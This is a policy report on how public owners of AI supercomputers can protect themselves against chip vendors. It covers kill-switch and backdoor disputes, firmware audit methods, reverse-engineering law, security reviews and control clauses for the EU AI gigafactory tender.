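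Portable code lets users move to another system before the machine becomes unusable. The centre can use its job records to find the programs that use the most computing time, and test those first on another make of accelerator. A few servers from a second vendor, or time at another centre, are enough for this. The test should compare results and speed, because a program that runs ten times slower is too slow to be a practical replacement. Code tied closely to CUDA may need months of work, which research grants rarely pay for.

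Buying half of a large machine from a second vendor gives stronger protection but costs more. The same 4,000 accelerators could be split evenly between two vendors, with 200 spares for each half. If one vendor withdraws and the 9 per cent rate applies, its half shrinks to about 1,385 in five years. The other half stays complete, so the centre keeps about 3,385 accelerators, or 85 per cent, compared with 69 per cent under a single vendor. The centre could also move outside users to the half that still gets security fixes, which is probably the bigger benefit.

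In return, the centre has to test two sets of drivers, train staff on both, stock two kinds of spares and help users run on either half. The largest jobs may not be able to use both halves at once, and smaller orders may earn smaller discounts. The £36 million for Cambridge's move to a second chip vendor also paid for six times the performance, so it overstates the cost of switching. Most centres would do better to keep a few test servers and agree with a centre that has the other make to take each other's urgent work. An owner of many machines, such as EuroHPC, can choose different vendors for different sites, and should count both chipmakers and server builders as vendors.

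## Give auditors enough access to test the vendor's claims

An owner with plenty of spares and trained staff still needs to know whether the vendor could stop its chips directly. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia over the H20, a slower accelerator designed to meet US export limits on sales to China. The regulator was concerned that someone could track the chips and turn them off remotely, according to Fortune (2025). It told Nvidia to explain the risks from "vulnerabilities and backdoors" (a backdoor is a hidden way past a system's protections) and to submit supporting material. It published no test results from an H20. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* notes that a summons isn't usually a penalty under Chinese law.

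Nvidia replied the same evening that its chips have no backdoors and give nobody a way to access or control them remotely. It then set out its case in a post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. The post cites the Clipper chip, a 1993 American encryption chip with built-in government access, in which researchers found serious flaws. It also distinguishes optional software that the user controls, such as a phone's remote wipe, from a control wired into the chip, which it compares to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake.

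Chinese authorities then sent companies notices discouraging use of the H20, especially for government and national security work, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025). Nvidia replied that the H20 wasn't meant for military use or government infrastructure, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia responds to claim China is urging local companies to avoid Nvidia*. On 21 August its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had "put to rest" the question of backdoors, according to IBTimes UK's *Inside Nvidia–China Fallout*. In September the regulator told Alibaba and other companies to stop testing another Nvidia chip and cancel their orders for it, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Tells Companies to Stop Buying Nvidia Chip With AI Uses* (2025).

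Both sides had commercial motives, since Nvidia wanted to sell chips and Beijing wanted Chinese companies to buy Chinese ones. Outsiders learned nothing from the dispute about what the H20's firmware does.

### What could settle such a claim

An auditor could prove that a chip has a kill switch by sending a command that stops it and having a second laboratory repeat the test. Proving that there is no kill switch is much harder, because the auditor has to rule out every way the chip could stop. The Open Compute Project (OCP), an industry group that shares designs for data-centre hardware, warns security reviewers that documenting the absence of a flaw takes "significantly more work" than showing one. An auditor should therefore test a narrower claim, such as "version 5 of this firmware has no code that stops the chip on an outside command", and record how thoroughly the reviewers looked.

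Nvidia's denial has some value, because the company would lose customers everywhere if somebody proved it false. But Nvidia is the party under examination, and its denial describes the chips as they were in 2025. In December 2026, Jensen Huang told a US Senate committee that the American government sets policy and that Nvidia's responsibility is "to comply fully" (Huang, 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*). That is consistent with the denial, but it means the denial can't cover firmware that a future law might require.

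A clean traffic log shows that the machine didn't contact unexpected addresses during the recording. A hidden function might stay inactive for years, activate on a set date, or arrive in the next signed update. Attestation doesn't detect a kill switch that the vendor itself put in the firmware, because the genuine firmware contains the switch and passes the check.

### Eight audit methods, from weakest to strongest

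The effort figures are rough estimates for one machine or one firmware release, and assume that the auditor already has people with the right skills.

| Method | What it can establish | Access needed | Who must agree | Effort | What stays unproven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Component list | Which parts and software the supplier says are inside | The list, and a server to compare it with | Supplier | Days | Whether the list is complete, and what the parts do |
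| Configuration and access logs | Who could log in, who did, and what they changed | Administrators' records | Operator | One or two weeks | Anything beneath the operating system, or that somebody deleted |
| Traffic capture | Which addresses the machine contacts, when, and how much it sends | A recorder on every outside link | Operator | A month to record, a week to analyse | The content of encrypted messages, and dormant functions |
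| Attestation | Which signed firmware each chip reports | Access to the servers, and the vendor's certificates and reference values | Operator | Days | What the firmware does |
| Binary analysis | How the finished code behaves, including hidden conditions | Firmware files and a device to test | Operator; the vendor too, if the law or licence requires it | Months | Code that nobody studied or could decrypt |
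| Source review | How the code should behave, including in rare cases | Source code, design documents and engineers | Vendor, and sometimes its suppliers | Weeks to months | Whether the chips run this code |
| Source review with a reproducible build | That the released firmware came from the reviewed source | Build tools and settings as well | Vendor, and sometimes its suppliers | A few more weeks the first time | Flaws that reviewers missed, and the circuits |
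| All of the above with hardware inspection | Whether sample chips match the design | Chips to take apart, a laboratory and design files | Owner for the chips, vendor for the files | Many months | The other chips, and very small changes |

An operator can do most of the first four without the vendor's help, and can use them to answer most of the questions in the register. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) adds a useful test for the buyer to run before accepting a delivery. The buyer tests a sample of accelerators by trying to read their protected memory from the server, checking their attestation reports and trying to load unsigned firmware, which the accelerators should reject. The draft standard is for AI laboratories that expect attacks from the most capable governments. Most public centres don't need the rest of it, but these tests might take only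 a few days.

A vendor could give the auditor one program's source code to review and ship a different program. A reproducible build lets the auditor check for this. The auditor compiles the reviewed source with the same tools and settings as the vendor, and should get a bit-for-bit identical file, except for the vendor's signature, which the auditor can't produce. If the files match, attestation can show which chips report running that version. If they don't, the vendor has to explain the difference, which may come from a hidden function or only a different compiler setting.

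Attestation still relies on start-up code and circuits that nobody can replace after manufacture. Thiergart and colleagues warn that someone who alters a chip in the factory could bypass all its other protections. X-rays can reveal an unexpected part on a board, but a laboratory can see a chip's circuits only by stripping it layer by layer, which destroys it. As with trial servers, a small sample can miss a rare problem. If somebody altered 1 per cent of a delivery, 20 random chips would probably include none of the altered ones. If the change is in the design, every chip has it, but it is hard to recognise among the 80 billion transistors of a chip like Nvidia's H100.

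### The locks reported in Polish trains

Binary analysis is the strongest method an owner might be able to use without the vendor's cooperation. Its best-known recent use in a public service was on Impuls trains made by the Polish manufacturer Newag. Lower Silesian Railways, which belongs to a regional government in Poland, had bought the trains, and an independent workshop called SPS won the contract to overhaul them. In 2022, several trains would not move after SPS reassembled them.

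SPS hired three engineers from Dragon Sector, a Polish group of security researchers. They extracted the software from the trains' control computers and studied it without the source code. They reported that it stopped a train from running under certain conditions. One was that the train had stayed for about ten days at coordinates matching a workshop, including those of Newag's competitors. Others involved a replaced part or a particular date. They also reported that an undocumented sequence of buttons in the driver's cab released a lock. In December 2023 they presented their work at a security conference in Hamburg and said that most of the roughly 30 trains they had examined contained such code.

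Newag denies putting any such locks in its software and has suggested that someone else tampered with it. The company sued SPS and the engineers for copyright infringement and unfair competition. At the end of 2024 the case was still before a Warsaw court, and prosecutors had opened investigations. The court may have ruled since then.

The engineers were working for a company that competes with Newag for maintenance work, so they weren't neutral. But their findings were much more specific than anything in the H20 dispute. Another expert with access to a train could check whether the code contains those coordinates and what happens when the train's computer receives them. It is harder to establish who wrote the code. Signed firmware would help, because a lock in a file with the vendor's valid signature must have come from the vendor or someone who had its signing key.

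An auditor looking for a kill switch in accelerators would have a harder job than the engineers in Poland, who started with trains that had visibly failed. The auditor may have thousands of chips that all work. An accelerator also contains several small processors with separate firmware, and the vendor may have encrypted some of it.

### What the law allows

Reverse engineering means working out how a product works by examining the finished version. Software licences, including those for Nvidia's drivers, commonly forbid it, but the law limits these bans.

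In the EU, the 2009 software directive lets a lawful user observe, study and test a program while running it, and a contract can't remove that right. Decompiling, which turns finished code back into something a programmer can read, is more restricted. The directive allows it when it is indispensable for making another program work with the first. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held in *Top System*, a case about software used by the Belgian government's recruitment office, that a lawful buyer may also decompile a program as far as necessary to correct errors that affect its operation. A contract may set out how the buyer does this but can't rule out correction altogether.

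A centre whose GPUs keep failing has a good argument for decompiling the code responsible. An auditor who wants to search working firmware for a hidden function has a weaker case, because there is no error to correct yet. EU trade-secret law generally lets people take apart a product they lawfully hold, but a valid contract can remove that right. The owner is much better off getting written permission before buying.

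In the United States, the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids breaking technical locks on copyrighted code. In October 2024, the Librarian of Congress renewed for three years an exemption that allows this for good-faith security research. The researcher must have acquired the device lawfully or have permission from the computer's owner or operator. The exemption doesn't cover giving other people tools for breaking the locks, and it doesn't override licence terms against reverse engineering, which American courts have sometimes enforced.

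Newag's lawsuit shows that engineers may have to defend their work in court even if they believe it was lawful. An owner that commissions such a study should get legal advice for the countries where the analysts work and agree in advance who pays if the vendor sues.

### OCP's SAFE reviews

Many of these legal problems disappear if the vendor invites the reviewers in. In October 2023, the Open Compute Project (2023) launched a programme for such reviews called the Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement (SAFE). Big cloud companies had been asking vendors for similar audits, and SAFE is meant to reduce the repetition through one shared review. According to *The OCP Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement (S.A.F.E.) Program*, it is also meant to ease vendors' objections to sharing source code.

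Kondziela, Dragusin and Anderson (2025), in *OCP S.A.F.E. How-to*, describe the process at NCC Group, one of the approved security companies:

1. The vendor provides design documents and circuit diagrams, and makes its engineers available. The reviewers check or write a threat model, a description of the attacks that the product should withstand.
2. They look for flaws in the firmware that could compromise a component. Depending on the threat model, they may also examine how components interact, and try physical attacks. In one recent project, they showed that electrical interference with a device's main chip could plausibly get past its firmware check.
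3. The vendor receives a detailed report, repairs the flaws and can ask for a new test.
4. If the vendor wants it, the reviewers write a short report for publication on GitHub, a site for sharing code.

The vendor commissions the OCP S.A.F.E. review, so presumably it also pays. The full report stays confidential and the reviewers sign a shorter version, according to *OCP S.A.F.E. Cybersecurity Services* (2026) by IOActive, a review company. IOActive recommends also examining the hardware design of a chip's most sensitive parts, such as its security processor.

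A SAFE review has no pass or fail result, and a published report may list unfixed flaws. A missing report is hard to interpret because the vendor may never have asked for a review or may have kept the result private. The reviewers can also refuse to write a short report if the vendor gave them too little information.

The launch announcement names AMD, Intel and the memory maker SK Hynix as participants, but not Nvidia. Microsoft says AMD was among the first to try out a published short report, for its MI300X accelerator. AMD said at the launch that it also hoped to save time on product audits, according to the Open Compute Project. Vendors can join at any time, so a buyer should search the public collection for the exact accelerator and firmware version it plans to buy.

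The reviews find real problems. NCC Group reported 26 vulnerabilities in Caliptra, the open security design, and its developers dealt with them before publication. Specialists in secure hardware designed Caliptra, and anyone could read its code. Closed accelerator firmware, which far fewer outsiders have read, probably has at least as many flaws.

Each endorsement applies to one firmware version of one product, so buyers have to check exactly what was reviewed. AMI says its open-source MegaRAC Community Edition completed a SAFE review in late 2024. A few months later, Eclypsium disclosed a login flaw in MegaRAC SPx, a different AMI product line that server makers were shipping. A buyer who remembered only that "MegaRAC" had a SAFE report could have wrongly assumed that the report covered SPx.

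SAFE reviewers mainly look for mistakes that an attacker could exploit. A function the vendor added on purpose, such as a licence check that slows the chip, might not count as a vulnerability because it works as designed. A public owner should therefore also ask for a list of every condition under which the firmware can slow or stop the accelerator, and who can trigger each one.

### How far to trust the code that stays closed

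Even a thorough review usually leaves some code that only the vendor has read. In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) faced this problem while testing one of Google's AI models. Google wanted to keep the model hidden from the testers, who wanted to keep their questions hidden from Google. They put both in an enclave, a protected part of a computer whose memory the hardware encrypts, on a cloud server with an Nvidia H100. In this method, each side checks a signed record of the enclave's software before sending in its secrets.

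Trask and colleagues want outsiders to be able to rebuild every layer of that software from public source code, except the lowest layers of the server's main processor, which Intel and AMD keep closed. They argue that trusting the vendor for these layers is "unavoidable" because the attestation report already depends on the vendor's own key. They also describe two limits on that trust. The firmware's security version affects the key that signs the report, so a server can't report a newer version than it runs, and a tester can reject old ones. Every customer also gets the same firmware, so a cloud operator can't give one victim a special version.

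The first part of this argument applies equally to GPUs. An H100's attestation report relies on Nvidia's key, so an auditor who accepts the report already trusts Nvidia at least partly. The second limit is weaker for a public owner, who is worried about the company that made the chip, whereas Trask and colleagues are worried about the company that runs the server. A vendor could send every customer identical firmware containing a condition that only one of them meets, such as a range of serial numbers. The train locks reported in Poland similarly depended on where a train was standing.

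Identical firmware does make such a trick riskier for the vendor, because any customer who finds the condition can warn all the others. Public owners can increase the vendor's risk by comparing firmware hashes when they compare reference values.

The test also shows how hard it is to meet the standard. Google's model needed some proprietary code that the project couldn't replace, so the testers couldn't inspect everything. Outsiders couldn't reproduce the builds of the enclave's operating system, because each build uses a private signing key. Google's own service verified the attestation. AVERI, the research institute that ran the questions, knew about the proprietary code and accepted it. Auditors of public machines will have to make similar compromises and should list them in their findings. According to Trask and colleagues, legal agreements and code review caused the main delays, and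 the computing was a smaller obstacle.

In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose new hardware that would reduce the need to trust the accelerator. Their design, flexHEG, puts the accelerator in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second, much simpler chip, called a guarantee processor, through which all the accelerator's incoming and outgoing data and instructions pass. The guarantee processor's design and code would be open source, so auditors from different countries could check them. Petrie and Aarne say that adding the same functions to existing accelerator firmware would be quicker, but harder for auditors to verify on a proprietary chip.

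FlexHEG was developed to let governments verify agreements about AI, but a public owner might use it to check what an accelerator sends out and to block outside commands. It couldn't prevent the accelerator's own firmware from stopping work on a set date, or repair that firmware after the vendor had left.

The guarantee processor could also become a kill switch. Petrie and colleagues suggest that it might block the accelerator unless it regularly installed an update, for example every three months. Depending on the version, the chip's owner alone or a group of states could set the rules. An optional mechanism could destroy the chip if someone tampered with the enclosure, but the design keeps this mechanism separate so that nobody can trigger it remotely. Open code would let an owner see all these powers, but the owner would still have to make sure that it held them.

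No public centre can buy flexHEG as a finished product. Petrie and Aarne estimate that accelerators with the hardware built in would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older ones in frontier AI development, counting from when a manufacturer starts work. A version added to existing accelerators, perhaps as a replacement for the network card, could come sooner but might be easier for an attacker to separate from the chip.

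### Access that a vendor could accept

Nvidia's post lists "independent validation" as part of proper product security, so a buyer can reasonably ask who did the validation and what they saw. Vendors have two serious objections to sharing firmware source code with auditors: it contains valuable trade secrets, and a leaked copy would help attackers find flaws in machines worldwide.

Both objections are reasons to control access tightly, and vendors have accepted such arrangements before. From 2010 Huawei, the Chinese telecoms equipment maker, paid for a centre in Banbury, England, where security-cleared staff examined its source code under the supervision of British officials. In 2018 the centre's oversight board said it could give only limited assurance, partly because staff couldn't confirm that the code they had studied matched the code in Britain's networks. The following year the board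 reported serious engineering defects, which British officials did not attribute to Chinese state interference. The centre's findings were useful, and they would have been better with reproducible builds from the start.

For an accelerator, workable terms could look like this:

- The review takes place in a room at the vendor or a neutral laboratory, on computers with no outside connection. Reviewers take their notes away after the vendor has checked them for trade secrets.
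- The owner chooses the reviewers from an agreed list, such as SAFE's approved companies. The vendor can object to a conflict of interest.
- The scope is the code that starts the chip, accepts updates, communicates, produces attestation reports, or can slow or stop the chip. Reviewers don't need the designs of the arithmetic circuits.
- Reviewers build the firmware themselves and compare it with the released file.
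- The owner and the vendor both receive the full report. The vendor gets a fixed period, perhaps 90 days, to repair flaws before a summary appears, and can remove secrets from the summary but not its conclusions.
- Later reviews cover only what has changed, so that they don't delay every release.

A harder objection is that China and other governments will ask for the same access if Nvidia grants it to Europe. A government's experts might find a flaw and keep it secret to use for spying. Using private reviewers who must report every flaw to the vendor reduces this danger but doesn't remove it, because the reviewers will remember what they have read. A vendor could reasonably refuse to admit any government's intelligence staff and still admit an independent laboratory.

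Auditors may also be refused access because the buyer has too little bargaining power. Britain was a valuable market for Huawei, but a university with a hundred GPU servers can probably get only an existing SAFE report and written answers. EuroHPC could commission one review for all its machines that use the same accelerator and share the full report with the hosts under confidentiality terms. It could ask for the access while several vendors are still competing for its next order. If the vendor refuses, the auditor should write "unknown" in the register's "inspect" column, even if the vendor confidently denies that it can inspect the machines.

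## Write control rights into the tender and contract

An owner should ask for control rights before it signs, because afterwards it has to negotiate each missing right with a company that already has the contract. The EU's call for tenders for AI gigafactories, which opened on 30 July 2026, shows what one large public buyer asks for and what it leaves out.

The EU defines a gigafactory as a site with at least three to four times as many advanced AI chips as JUPITER, the EU's most powerful existing AI centre. The tender specifications, EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026), provide for up to seven gigafactories in two sizes. They measure size in units of Nvidia's H100 chip, so one of Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin chips counts as about seven H100s.

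### Buying time instead of a machine

EuroHPC owns JUPITER but will own nothing in the gigafactories. Article 12b of their legal basis, the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026), gave it a choice. The EU can pay up to 17 per cent of the cost of the computing equipment and own that part for at least five years, or spend up to the same amount on a guaranteed purchase of computing time. In either case, one or more member countries must at least match the EU's money.

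The call uses the second option. An industry-led consortium raises the rest of the money, owns the site and pays to run it. The last column below divides the EU's maximum contribution by 0.17 to show how much equipment a consortium must buy before it can receive the full amount.

| Size | Minimum accelerators, first phase | Minimum accelerators, complete | EU money, first phase | EU maximum, both phases | Equipment needed for the maximum |
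|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium (Lot 1, four sites) | 25,000 | 75,000 | €100 million | €500 million | €2.9 billion |
| Large (Lot 2, three sites) | 40,000 | 100,000 | €200 million | €1 billion | €5.9 billion |

EuroHPC JU estimates the total cost of a gigafactory at €4–5 billion or more. A large site costing €5 billion would reach the cap at €850 million even if it spent the full €5 billion on equipment.

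Paying 17 per cent of the equipment cost buys less than 17 per cent of the computing time, because the price of an hour also has to cover buildings, electricity, staff and profit. If the equipment costs €1 billion and everything else adds another €1 billion over five years, an EU contribution of €170 million buys 170 ÷ 2,000, or 8.5 per cent, of the time. Matching money from member countries brings the public share to 17 per cent, and the volume discounts requested in the call would raise it further.

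As a customer, the public can cancel its own jobs and complain about poor service, but the consortium has the power to operate, update and stop the machine. If a public project needs a large block of chips for an exceptionally heavy job, such as training a big model, the consortium only has to provide it "on a best-efforts basis".

### What the call requires

The specifications are stricter than many public contracts about who may run the site, but they are much less specific about what the chip vendor may do.

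| Subject | Required | Missing from the main specifications |
|---|---|---|
| EU control | Owners from the EU must control the coordinator, the company that leads the consortium | A matching ownership test for the hosting entity, which may employ the administrators |
| Operation | Staff of the host or coordinator carry out system administration, maintenance and disaster recovery inside the EU | A right for public buyers to take over if they fail |
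| Remote access | The site blocks "unauthorised" outside access, and logs and telemetry stay in the EU | Rules for sessions that the operator does authorise |
| Updates | A European-controlled software stack within four years of opening | A minimum support period for firmware, and a right to refuse or reverse an update |
| Suppliers | No subcontracting of core operations to companies established outside the EU | Clear coverage of ordinary suppliers, who mostly don't count as subcontractors |
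| Audit | A technical audit before opening and another after expansion | Access to the vendors' code and support records |

Bidders also accept a model framework contract when they submit a tender, so a public buyer should check that contract for the missing terms before asking for new ones. The regulation requires the agreement with each consortium to give the EU "effective and proportionate scrutiny and control". That wording is broad enough to cover all the missing terms.

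The definition of control is thorough, including vetoes, board seats, and commercial or financial links as well as majority ownership. But the test applies to the coordinator, while the hosting entity only has to be established in an EU country, so the European subsidiary of an American company might qualify as host. The ban on subcontracting has a similar limit. A vendor's engineer in California works for a company established outside the EU, but one in Munich may work for the vendor's German subsidiary, even though both may take instructions from the same head office.

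The rule on telemetry is stronger. Operational data must stay in the EU and under the jurisdiction of a member state. A gigafactory that sent GPU readings to Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence service would probably break this rule unless Nvidia could keep the readings in the EU and out of reach of American law.

The European software could arrive too late to make much difference under the first contract. A consortium has up to 18 months to open the site and then provides five years of service. If it takes the full four years allowed for the software, the public gets one year of service with it. The requirement covers cloud and AI software but not accelerator firmware, and the call asks for open source "as much as possible". The specifications encourage European chips but don't require them. Their sample list of accelerators has eight from Nvidia, two from AMD and one from Google.

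Each gigafactory also has a public governance body, made up of the Commission and the countries that pay. The consortium needs its approval before it can:

- give access to foreign organisations that raise concerns about the EU's security, interests or autonomy;
- change the site's ultimate ownership, move critical assets out of the EU or carry out a major financial restructuring;
- significantly change the site's strategic purpose.

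This body could therefore block the sale of a gigafactory, but its listed powers don't include refusing a firmware update, ending a vendor's remote session or ordering a shutdown. The specifications also call for enough backup power to run for 48 to 72 hours without the grid, so a government that persuaded the electricity company to disconnect the site might have to wait up to three days for the machines to stop.

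### The exemption for large customers

A gigafactory needs customers who will commit to large amounts of computing before it opens. Under the call, these "anchor customers" can include hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies. They may keep "operational autonomy" over the computing capacity they rent and the services they sell from it, and those services are exempt from the general sovereignty conditions.

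Suppose an American cloud company rents 60 per cent of a site. The European host still runs the building and the underlying machine, but the American company chooses the software, administers the part it rents and is subject to American law for its customers' data. The main specifications set no maximum share for such customers. Bidders only have to present a plan for widening their customer base over time.

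Even with the exemption, the operator has to screen the end users of the whole site, including an anchor customer's, and prevent leaks between customers at the infrastructure level. It also keeps physical control of the power supply, but stopping a server used by a customer that pays most of the bills would be expensive. An auditor with access to the host's records might also see little of what happens inside that customer's part of the site.

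Critics of this arrangement would reserve the capacity for European organisations and admit others only with prior approval. They argue that public money shouldn't help the cloud companies whose dominance the programme is supposed to reduce. A consortium's bankers would reply that a signed contract with a hyperscaler is among the best security for a loan. A reasonable compromise would be to cap each anchor customer's share and lower the cap every year.

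### How many points control is worth

Bidders respond to the scoring as well as to the rules. In the gigafactory call, half the final score comes from quality, a quarter from the scale and services of the site, and a quarter from price. The technical part makes up 40 per cent of the quality score, so each technical point adds 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 to the final score.

| Criterion | Most it can add to a final score of 100 |
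|---|---|
| Supply-chain security, including vendor lock-in | 1.6 |
| Quality of service, including cybersecurity and operation by EU staff | 3 |
| EU added value, including technological sovereignty | 6 |
| Number of accelerators | 12.5 |
| Price | 25 |

A bidder with the minimum acceptable mark for supply-chain security, 4 out of 8, scores only 0.8 points less overall than one with full marks. For a medium-sized site, each extra 1,000 H100-equivalents in the first phase adds 0.2 points, up to a limit of 50,000. The bidder could make up the difference with 4,000 more H100-equivalents, or about 550 Vera Rubin chips.

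The EU does treat control as important, since its rules on location and EU control are pass-or-fail. But a bidder gains little by persuading a chip vendor to accept an awkward clause, so a buyer that needs a right should make it a condition of the tender.

### The case for a market-led model

Seven gigafactories at €4–5 billion each would cost €28–35 billion. The EU and its member countries plan to contribute up to €10 billion in total, but most of that isn't certain. *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’* (Stan, 2026) points out that the EU has committed only about €1 billion, and that the chips will still be American. The EuroHPC JU expects the public purchases to help attract more than €20 billion of private investment (*The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call*, 2026).

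The public also takes less risk. Payments begin only when a site is ready to operate, so the consortium bears the cost of delays. The public isn't left with ageing chips either, and the price of later purchases follows the market:

new price = original price × (0.8 × inflation ratio × computing price ratio + 0.2)

If the cost of renting comparable chips halves while the inflation index rises by 10 per cent, the public pays 0.8 × 1.1 × 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.64 of the original price. It gets most of the benefit of falling prices without selling old equipment.

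Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) describes the public contribution as "guaranteed demand" and argues that the plan is a risky way to pursue sovereignty. The criticism is fair about control, because the public helps make the investment safe but has no machine when the contract ends and no automatic right to use the next one.

But owning 17 per cent of a gigafactory would still have left EuroHPC dependent on the chip vendor's firmware, as it is at JUPITER, and it would also have had to persuade the majority owner. Buying computing time is a sensible way to get a lot of computing quickly, provided the contract includes the rights an owner would otherwise have to arrange for itself. Confidential or urgent public work, however, is safer on machines that public bodies own and run.

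### No bids to judge yet

The original deadline for bids was 12 November 2026. On 22 October, Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported that the Commission had moved it to 3 December after receiving no bids. The absence of bids is weak evidence of a lack of interest, because companies often submit large bids in the last few days before a deadline.

On 5 November, EuroHPC JU gave bidders for medium-sized sites until 4 February 2027, so that national governments could finish their budget procedures. It also said it would disregard every draft or tender already in its system, for technical reasons, and asked bidders to resubmit them. At the end of November, the deadline for large sites moved to 30 December, according to El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* (2026). One expected bidder for a large site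 is a Spanish consortium that includes the national and Catalan governments, Banco Santander and Telefónica.

The Commission still plans to choose the winners in early 2027. Until then, there are no contracts to examine. EuroHPC could amend the call before that, though a major change would probably mean giving bidders more time.

It will also have some bargaining power later. About €4 billion of the EU's possible €5 billion is for the second phase, and a consortium must meet its contractual obligations before receiving any of that money. If those obligations included a successful shutdown drill and disconnection test, the consortium would have a strong reason to pass both.

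### Eight clauses to ask for

The clauses below would suit a purchased machine and, with small changes, a contract for computing time. The prices are rough estimates. The figure for spares covers two years without a vendor, at the 3 and 9 per cent failure rates used earlier for planning.

| Clause | Purpose | Test of compliance | Likely price |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-site licences that don't expire | Software keeps running after a dispute or vendor withdrawal | Disconnect a test server, set its clock two years ahead and restart it; jobs run at full speed | Several years' subscription fees in advance |
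| Approval of every remote session | The vendor can't act on the machine without the operator's knowledge | The vendor tries to connect without approval and fails | Staff time and some slower repairs |
| Support period and notice of its end | Fixes continue for the machine's planned life, and the owner has two years to prepare for their end | The vendor gives an end date for every component, including firmware | Perhaps 5–10 per cent of the purchase price for each extra year |
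| Spares on site | Repairs continue without deliveries | Staff count the spares and run jobs on a random sample | 6–18 per cent of the cost of the accelerators |
| Escrow with a trial rebuild | Someone else can maintain the software | An outside engineer builds and installs it using only the deposit | Thousands of euros a year for storage, and tens of thousands for each rebuild |
| Step-in rights | A replacement team can take over from a failing operator | The team runs the machine for a day without the usual administrators | Legal fees, a team on call and perhaps dearer loans |
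| Audit access | The owner can check the vendor's claims | The auditor picks a firmware release and gets the agreed access within 30 days | Tens of thousands of euros for logs, hundreds of thousands for source code |
| Exit help | Users and data can move elsewhere | Staff move one real project using only the handover documents | An agreed number of engineer days |

A clause on remote access could read: "The supplier shall connect only after the operator has approved the engineer, the task and the finishing time. The operator may record or end any session without affecting the warranty." Without the wording on the warranty, an operator who cut off a suspicious session might later have to pay for the repair.

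Each clause also needs a remedy the owner can use without going to court, because a lawsuit can take years and the machine may stay down in the meantime. The owner could hold back 5 or 10 per cent of the purchase price until the vendor has passed every test. If the vendor later misses its repair deadlines, the contract could let the owner hire another company at the vendor's expense.

Requiring every control right may drive away bidders or raise the price by more than the rights are worth. The owner can instead make a few clauses compulsory and ask bidders to price the others separately. If a bidder wants €3 million for a sixth year of support, the owner can compare that with the cost of extra spares, or of replacing the machine a year earlier.

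### Escrow deposits that work

An escrow agreement often fails because nobody has tried to use the deposit. The code may be out of date or need a build tool that only the vendor has. The deposit should contain the source code, build tools, settings, test programs and instructions for each major release. Once a year, an engineer from outside the vendor should build the software on a clean computer, compare the result with the version in use and install it on a test server.

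The agreement also has to state exactly when the agent releases the deposit. Reasonable conditions include the vendor's insolvency, the end of support without a replacement product, and failure to fix a critical security flaw within, say, 60 days. If the vendor can dispute each release in court, the machine may become unsafe to run before the owner gets the code.

Escrow works best for software that the operator can install freely, such as a small company's management program. At JUPITER, ParTec's part of the management stack would be a good candidate. Escrow is harder for accelerator firmware because the chip still requires Nvidia's signature on it, and no sensible vendor would deposit its main signing key. If the chip's design allows it, the vendor could instead deposit a final signed release that makes the buyer's chips accept the buyer's own key.

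Escrow also protects much better against bankruptcy than against a government order. American export rules can still apply to US technology after it leaves the country, so an escrow agent in Luxembourg might need an American licence to hand over American source code, even if every release condition had been met.

Open-source code avoids the release conditions. In the early 2000s, US Energy Department laboratories used contracts to help pay for the development of Lustre, an open-source file system for supercomputers. Oracle acquired Lustre with Sun Microsystems in 2010 and soon stopped most work on it. Because the code was open, laboratories and companies could form an association, OpenSFS, and pay other engineers to continue developing the file system, which LUMI uses today.

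The laboratories had written the important condition into a development contract years before they needed it. They also had money and access to engineers who knew the code. A centre with neither would gain little from even a perfect escrow deposit.

### Taking over from an operator

Step-in rights let the buyer, or a company it chooses, run a service temporarily when the supplier can't. The British government's Model Services Contract, a template for large outsourcing deals, includes them and requires suppliers to prepare an exit plan. A supercomputer contract should list the events that let the buyer step in, such as insolvency, a long outage or a change of ownership that breaks the EU-control rules.

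The replacement team needs administrator passwords, diagrams, licences it can legally use and supplier contracts that continue after the takeover. It also needs practice. At a public centre this is fairly simple, because the centre's own staff usually run the machine and only have to replace the vendor's engineers.

At a gigafactory, banks that have lent billions of euros will want their own right to replace a failing operator, and will normally want to use it before the public buyers use theirs. The public buyers should therefore agree with the banks in advance who acts, how quickly, and whether public jobs continue meanwhile. They should also settle what happens to an anchor customer's part of the site. If the replacement team can't log in to 60 per cent of the servers, it will run the building but not most of the machines.

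Help with leaving a provider is easier to get. From 12 January 2027, the EU's Data Act generally bars cloud providers from charging customers to switch to another provider. This should help with moving data, though it won't pay for rewriting a program tied to CUDA. Public buyers should ask for common file formats, copies of containers and several months of overlap between the old service and the new one.

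### Which rights a single buyer can win

A university buying a hundred servers can probably get the right to approve remote sessions, a stock of spares, clear support dates and help at the end of the contract, because the vendor already sells these or can provide them at little cost. It may also get source code escrow from a small software company that wants the order. It has little chance of seeing Nvidia's source code or changing its licence terms.

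Public owners need to buy together to get those rights. The regulation already allows EuroHPC to negotiate framework contracts for advanced AI processors, and gigafactory consortia may buy through them. One contract could set the firmware support period, offline licences and audit terms for all seven sites. If EuroHPC also used it for its own supercomputers and opened it to national centres, the university with a hundred servers could buy on the same terms.

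According to El Derecho, the Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to help consortia get hardware, as part of a recent trade agreement with the United States. The tender specifications also encourage bidders to get letters from their own suppliers. Such a letter normally records a plan and doesn't bind either side. It may help a consortium get chips in 2028, but the consortium will still need a contract that obliges the vendor to fix the chips' firmware in 2033.

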